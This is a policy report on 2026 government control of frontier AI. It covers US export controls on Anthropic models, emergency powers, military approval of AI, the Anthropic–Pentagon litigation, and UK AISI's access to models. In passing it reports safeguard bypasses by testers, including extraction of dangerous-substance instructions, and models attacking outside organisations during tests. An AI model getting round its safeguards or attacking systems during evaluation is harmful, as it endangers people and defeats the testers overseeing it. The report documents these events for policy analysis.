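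CAISI's clearest contribution came afterwards. Its researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that other officials had considered too weak. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and outsiders cannot check it against CAISI's findings because White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

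Anthropic also reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

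The government had an argument for treating Fable differently from other models. Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from using Mythos's full abilities, so a bypass could expose more than it would in a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. David Sacks, who advises the administration, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. That is right only if the bypass gave access to Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic denies that it did, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

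### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after they were imposed, and Fable became available again the next day.

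Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think that is impossible for any current model, so the government accepted a much weaker standard.

Lutnick's last letter records Anthropic's promises to find and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back but set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access, help from its staff and significant computing power. CAISI may therefore gain better access to Anthropic's models because another part of its department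 had been willing to coerce the company.

There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily people could find it. CAISI already has the skills to test much of this.

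In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. It complained that Lutnick had not used such a process.

### The claim that the government does not approve releases

In early July a White House official denied that the government had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Yet OpenAI had first released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

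Lutnick had also posted that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

The White House is correct that no law requires a developer to get permission before a release, and President Trump's June order disclaims any licence requirement. But Anthropic released its models without an objection and lost them three days later, so other developers have good reason to make sure officials are content before releasing anything. One person familiar with the matter described this to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

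The government may have gone further since. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC source who said developers would need government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official again said participation was voluntary.

### Powers for an emergency

In a war, ministers and officials would have other laws to choose from. The table covers four American powers and two British ones.

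| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Can it compel supply? | Can it halt a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | The President, who delegates it to departments | A need to promote national defence | Yes | Only indirectly, by diverting resources such as computing |
| Export controls (US) | Commerce Department | A risk to national security or foreign policy | No | Yes, for foreign users, though its reach over remote access is disputed |
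| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | The President, often acting through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Not in normal use | Possibly, for dealings with foreigners |
| Supply-chain exclusion (US) | The Pentagon and other departments | A finding that a supplier is a security risk | No | No, but it stops use by the department and its contractors |
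| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | Ministers, through emergency regulations | War, terrorism or another emergency threatening serious damage | Probably, within the UK | Yes, within the UK |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK, 2021) | A secretary of state | Someone gaining control of a sensitive company or asset | No | It can block a sale or licence, but not an ordinary public release |

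The Defense Production Act is the clearest power to compel. It lets a president make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any use today depends on later extensions, which Congress would very likely grant in a war. In 2023 President Biden used the act to order developers to report on their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and, according to Axios, had not invoked the act against AI companies by the summer of 2026.

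A president's power to use the act to make a developer remove a model's safeguards is less certain. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a product it does not supply, and that its usual terms include limits on how the model is used. The first argument would be weaker if the developer had already made a version without safeguards for CAISI.

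A president could also use the act to allocate scarce resources, for example by reserving data centres for military work. That could leave a developer without enough computing power to launch a new model, but the delay would only be a side effect of supplying the armed forces.

Emergency economic powers are well suited to cutting off a foreign country's access to a model. The Treasury has already used them to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from these powers, and Harvard Law Review suggests that a model and its answers may qualify.

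Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon used its power to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, in a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models. This barred the armed forces, and defence contractors on Pentagon work, from using the models, though they remained available to the public. Anthropic is fighting the decision in court.

In Britain the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers the broadest power. In an emergency, they can make regulations to seize property or ban an activity if existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A minister could use the act to take over a data centre in Kent, but not to get a model from a company that keeps it on servers in California.

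Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to block some transfers of technology as well as takeovers. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could probably also block a British developer from licensing a model's weights to a Chinese company. The act would be much harder to apply to a public launch, because no particular buyer gains control of the model.

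### The European Union's exclusion for military systems

The European Union has a civilian regulator with a standing power over general-purpose models, which Britain and the United States lack. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate such a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. The act set August 2026 as the date for the Commission to start enforcing these rules, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

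The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that commissions a targeting system for its own use does not have to satisfy the European Commission. If the developer also sells the system to hospitals or police forces, the act still covers the civilian product. The Commission could therefore order a model off the European market while a European army went on using a military system built from it.

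### Whether emergency law favours supply

Export controls, economic sanctions, supply-chain exclusion and investment screening all exist to stop something, while the Civil Contingencies Act can be used either to restrain or to compel. In 2026 the American government used two of the powers in the table against Anthropic, one to limit foreign access and the other to end military use. Someone who expects the institutes to lose influence in a war might argue that emergency law favours supply over restraint because it is made for getting weapons and supplies. That is true of the Defense Production Act, but not of most of the other powers in the table.

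However, these powers are mostly aimed at foreigners and at suppliers the government distrusts. None of them lets a civilian tester stop the armed forces from using a model they want. The Pentagon can exclude a developer, but it also decides whether it needs that developer's product.

The government could also use both kinds of power on the same model. In a war, the Commerce Department could ban foreign access to a model because it was too good at hacking, while the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to get priority access to it. CAISI's test could provide the evidence for both decisions, but CAISI would have no legal power over either.

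## Who approves AI for military use, and whether the institutes have a part in it

In both the US and the UK, the defence ministry decides whether to approve AI for military use. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a formal role in that decision, and no public rule requires the ministry to wait for an institute's results. The institutes' findings can still reach the people who decide. The Pentagon's AI office was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, which designs and runs tests with CAISI, and Dstl has been a partner of UK AISI since early 2025.

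### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The best public account of how a commercial model came into military use comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government vetted Anthropic's Claude models before the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting the company before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys services for the whole federal government, approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified work in the cloud. A month later the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

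Since March 2025 military users have had their own versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, which they reach through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version's security and evaluate its answers before the Pentagon approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its responses with baseline scores and with what people would write. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

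This is closer to a reliability test than most of CAISI's work, because the evaluators test the version that staff will use, on the kind of task staff will give it. But the Pentagon has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or whether any version has failed.

The table lists the people who can refuse along the American route. Some of the later steps apply only to weapons.

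| Step | Who can refuse | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The developer | The government can retaliate or try to compel supply |
| Clearance for secret work | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Concerns the company, not the quality of the model |
| Permission to run on a network | The official who accepts the security risk | Other offices can reuse an approval already given |
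| Contract | The buying office | Must insist on "any lawful use" |
| Evaluation of a new version | The Pentagon, with cloud providers | Results stay inside the government and its suppliers |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Required for weapons |
| Senior review | Three senior officials | Covers some autonomous weapons, and can be waived |
| Operational testing | DOT&E, by rejecting a test plan or reporting a failure | Covers programmes on its list, and others decide whether to buy |
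| Use in an operation | The commander | Depends on what the commander knows about the model |

The President and the Defense Secretary can also forbid a product at any stage, as they did with Claude.

### Autonomous weapons and the waiver

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording allows some weapons to fire without a person approving each shot.

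Many new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they must be satisfied that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.

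The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need, which could describe almost anything a commander requests during a major war. A waiver removes the stage at which senior officials would ask for evidence of reliability. The Deputy Secretary cannot waive the legal review, in which military lawyers judge whether the weapon can be used in accordance with the law of war.

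The directive also leaves out much of what frontier models do. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, and weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator do not need the senior review. An officer could therefore use a language model to rank a hundred possible targets without the three officials approving the model, as long as a person chose which ones to strike. CAISI's strongest evidence is about cyberattacks, so the directive does not require anyone to consider it.

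Congress has added some duties in its annual defence authorisation acts, but they fall on the Pentagon rather than the institutes. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. The act for 2025 requires periodic reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its AI office, to assess AI models, and to produce a standard method of assessment by June 2027. It also directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's published security guidance when writing security rules for AI suppliers.

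Of all the provisions in these acts, that last one comes closest to a link with CAISI, and it concerns NIST's general publications. None of the provisions requires CAISI to test AI before the military uses it. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 likewise assigned the writing of national security test methods to the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and to the Director of National Intelligence.

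### Thirty days to field a new model

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them for contractors. The main memorandum, the department's AI strategy, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth wanted the latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that cannot meet the deadline is less likely to win the contract. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares this with the 18 months Microsoft took to get OpenAI's GPT-4 onto the government's Top Secret cloud.

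Some of those 18 months went to engineering and paperwork that did not test whether GPT-4 gave good answers, and Hegseth tried to cut that part. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that he told the AI office to speed up "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the work. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute.

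Thirty days leaves time for automated software tests but hardly for exercises with soldiers, so the Pentagon will be under pressure to rely on automated tests. CAISI could supply some of these tests quickly, and its results would help the Pentagon meet the deadline.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to act as a "wartime" office. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office has to field models quickly and also lead the team that Congress wanted for assessing them. Its head, Cameron Stanley, answers to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development.

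It has also become harder to find out who in the office is responsible for what. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's website now lists only Stanley and his deputy. The Pentagon would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. An anonymous source said that the programme's director, appointed only in August, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was a real risk of AI "being misused or misapplied".

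### The cuts to the weapons testers

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it did not want the officials who buy weapons to be the only judges of whether they work. The office approves the plans for realistic tests of the programmes it oversees and reports the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress. The law bars full-scale production of major weapons until the office has reported. The office can embarrass the Pentagon and delay production, but it cannot cancel a programme.

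Hegseth has cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, from 126 to 30 and removed 90 programmes from its oversight, according to Government Accountability Office figures reported in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Pentagon presents this as part of a wider effort to streamline the department. Some of the removed programmes may have needed little attention. But the staff cuts came just as the Pentagon began to field new AI models faster, and testing software that changes every few weeks takes more work than testing a missile that stays the same for years.

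On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, withdrew 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from the public website. Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said it removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

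The risk is real, because AI makes it much easier to search thousands of pages for a weakness that shows up across several reports. But anyone could download these reports for years, and China's intelligence services have presumably kept copies, so the restriction will protect future reports far better than old ones. It also takes away American researchers' and journalists' main public source on whether weapons work, apart from a yearly assessment by the Government Accountability Office.

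Senator Elizabeth Warren called the withdrawal a "dangerous reversal" and asked whether Henninger had misled Congress. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised to inform the public about problems "to the maximum extent possible". Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the withdrawal was also unlawful. He cited the 1983 act, which calls for unclassified annual reports, and a 2011 law under which the Pentagon should post them online.

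The Pentagon had briefly removed the reports once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

CAISI could not easily fill the gap. It has no soldiers, ranges or aircraft, and in June the White House told it to stop publishing its own assessments, seven weeks before Henninger withdrew hers.

### The British route

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which it issued in November 2024. The rules apply to AI throughout the ministry, including office software, so they cover more than the American directive on weapons.

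A project team must assess the ethical and safety risks of its system and produce evidence that it works reliably in its intended setting. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Riskier projects go to more senior people for approval, and the most serious can go to ministers. The project's own leaders, the senior officer, an approvals committee or a minister can therefore stop a system or send it back for more tests.

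A new weapon also needs a legal review. Britain has accepted Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must decide whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre do these reviews. To approve a weapon that uses AI to recognise tanks, for example, they would need to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for one.

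Dstl can help provide such evidence, but it normally only advises, and those accountable for the system make the decision. British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American wording on human judgement.

UK AISI has no power to approve or reject AI for military use under these rules. The obvious informal route for its findings is through Dstl. For example, if UK AISI found that a model's safeguards failed when users wrote in code words, Dstl could warn a military team that planned to use the same model. No public document shows this happening, and Kyle announced the partnership as a way of assessing threats.

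In an emergency, the ministry can use a faster procedure to buy equipment. Officials could also relax Publication 936 because the ministry wrote it, but that reason would not justify dropping the legal review, which a treaty requires.

### What Anthropic would not allow

The best publicly documented refusal in 2026 came from a developer, Anthropic. Its terms for military customers already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or enforce the terms technically.

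In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's hub for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A tester could check the claim about reliability by measuring how often Claude chose the wrong target under realistic conditions, but the claim about surveillance concerns what a government should be allowed to do, which no test could settle. There is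 no public sign that either side asked CAISI or DOT&E to examine the reliability claim.

Hegseth answered that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and commanders need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers if it did not want Claude on Anthropic's terms.

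The two men met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential, although the first treated it as a danger to national security.

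Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the Pentagon's four-page risk assessment and was still negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here".

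### Two rulings on one dispute

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier that might compromise its systems.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and permanently blocked one of the designations, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Lin found that it could not, because a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it and Anthropic cannot access it there. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) quotes her as writing that the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. She concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

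On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic can train a model to refuse some tasks before delivering it, so he did not need to suppose that the company would tamper with an installed model. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

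Both judges could be right about the technology. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but the way it trains the model affects what the model will refuse. Such refusals are ordinarily found by testing before installation, and the Pentagon already evaluates each new version. Lin noted that the Pentagon's case did not explain why those tests would be insufficient. The government repeatedly cited an example of refusals from a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude.

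Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She objected to its use against an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, urged the full court in October to reconsider. They warned that no developer could promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

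Anthropic asked for that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

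Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a secondary account, reports that he told CNBC the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much broader than the two restrictions that Lin treated as undisputed.

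Nor has the government avoided Anthropic entirely. By April the NSA had reportedly begun to use Mythos.

Other developers have kept their own limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how these limits fit with Hegseth's rule that every contract must allow any lawful use. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company had lost.

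### Claude in the war with Iran

The Pentagon used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran after declaring Anthropic a risk. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign. CNBC reported the same in November.

This was consistent with Trump's order, which allowed six months for the change, and with the Pentagon chief information officer's instruction to staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. It also suggests that officials did not really expect sabotage, though they may have judged that removing Claude during the fighting was the greater danger.

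The war also affected the court case. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

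The same court recorded that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The versions used during the war should therefore have gone through the usual vetting, including the Pentagon's evaluation of each new version. Anthropic's terms still banned lethal autonomous warfare, although the company could not check whether the Pentagon complied.

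Little else is public. The Pentagon has not disclosed which versions of Claude it used, what staff asked them to do, how often the answers were wrong, or whether anyone refused or withdrew approval for any use. It also has not disclosed whether DOT&E tested any system containing Claude before the war, or whether the Deputy Secretary waived a senior review for any weapon used in the war. If Claude only analysed intelligence or suggested targets for people to approve, no such review was necessary.

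No public source shows that CAISI or UK AISI tested a model for use in the war, advised on its use or investigated a mistake afterwards. Both institutes had tested Claude models in earlier years. In November 2024 they published a joint assessment of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. Pentagon evaluators could have read that report, and those in the TRAINS Taskforce may have seen later, unpublished results.

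## How the British institute depends on American models and American permission

UK AISI could test Claude because Anthropic chose to let it. The institute's agreements with developers are voluntary, and nearly all the companies that make the leading models are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American developers to keep new models from the British testers until American government testers had finished, and for several weeks it was unclear whether UK AISI would keep its early access.

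### Why access is easy to withdraw

Developers have good reason to work with UK AISI. Its roughly 100 employees, some from intelligence agencies and technology companies, find weaknesses that the developers can fix. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile in The Indian Express, reports that they got round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos.

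But a developer can cut off a tester within hours. Anthropic did this to all its users in June, when Lutnick's order led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The British and American institutes had promised in an April 2024 agreement to share access to models, but the agreement made no visible difference.

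A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lutnick's order therefore came too late to prevent those tests, but as worded it would have required the institute's British researchers to get an American licence to continue.

In the same debate a peer claimed that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that extracted instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but not the findings. The peer wanted Parliament to let the institute delay or prevent launches in Britain, but the minister replied that existing sector regulators were better placed to judge the risks. The peer's proposal would give American companies a commercial reason to submit their models, because a company that refused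 might lose its British customers. It would be much less useful if Washington told the companies not to cooperate.

### The model that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and said that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing, although comparable American bodies had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing the FT, said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. In the same month Anthropic gave the European Union's cyber security agency the older Mythos 5.

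The opposition politician Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe, LBC reported. He did not say whether the institute had lost access.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He confirmed that the institute had lost access, but blamed no one. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that he said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable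 models. By writing "some", he accurately conceded that it did not have early access to all of them.

On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute's staff, heard nothing definite for almost two months, and then received a date when MPs would be away.

### The reported request from the White House

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The same office had helped persuade OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6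 in June.

The administration official said Washington wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said the British would have to wait "because they're American companies" and claimed this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

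The official described an order of testing in which the Americans go first, although some British news reports called it a ban. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, possibly because American testers had already finished with it. Going second may still be of very little use, because President Trump's June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it, and a developer in a hurry might launch as soon as the Americans finish.

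The American argument deserves some weight, because models had attacked outside organisations during tests, including a test run by UK AISI, and every additional tester is another place where that can happen. On 1 October the institute published an account of how it had since tightened its security and what work remained. No source suggests that the British incident led to the American request, but it would have made it harder for Britain to object.

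Another possible motive is politics. Burnham met Trump in New York two days before Politico's report. That week, Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help write global standards for AI, while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". White House officials may not have wanted to help the institute that Burnham's plan relied on. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, so the disagreement in New York cannot explain the first refusal.

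Nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. At the launch, the company said only that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and foreign partners. It had reason to avoid another dispute with the government after the export controls in June and its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains.

### Access returns in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change.

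Narayan gave the official version the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the institute's scientists were now testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. He also said the government had been working for weeks with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. Those talks, he said, ran from a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland to the UN General Assembly (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the speech at length). "Retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

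Narayan named only one model, which came from Google. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his speech did not prove that the institute had received the models in dispute.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed in effect |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | De Zoete's letter and a Cabinet Office statement | Confirmed |
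| The White House asked for new models to go to American testers first | Two anonymous sources in Politico, and an unnamed British official | Reported |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | The timing, and suspicion among British officials | Unproven |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph | Reported |
| UK AISI was testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October | Narayan's speech | Confirmed |

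Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he described no written promise from Washington.

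Companies can also refuse British requests for their own reasons. METR, an American non-profit that studies AI capabilities, wrote a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which Anthropic published with commercially sensitive passages removed. In late November Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

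### Ways to depend less on Washington

Britain's most expensive response to this dependence is to build more AI technology of its own. The minister in the Lords put the investment at £1.6 billion, with £500 million going directly into British AI firms and £1.1 billion into hardware. The aim is to gain bargaining power by making some things that no other country can do without. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wanted the government to fund a British model as well, which he said would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

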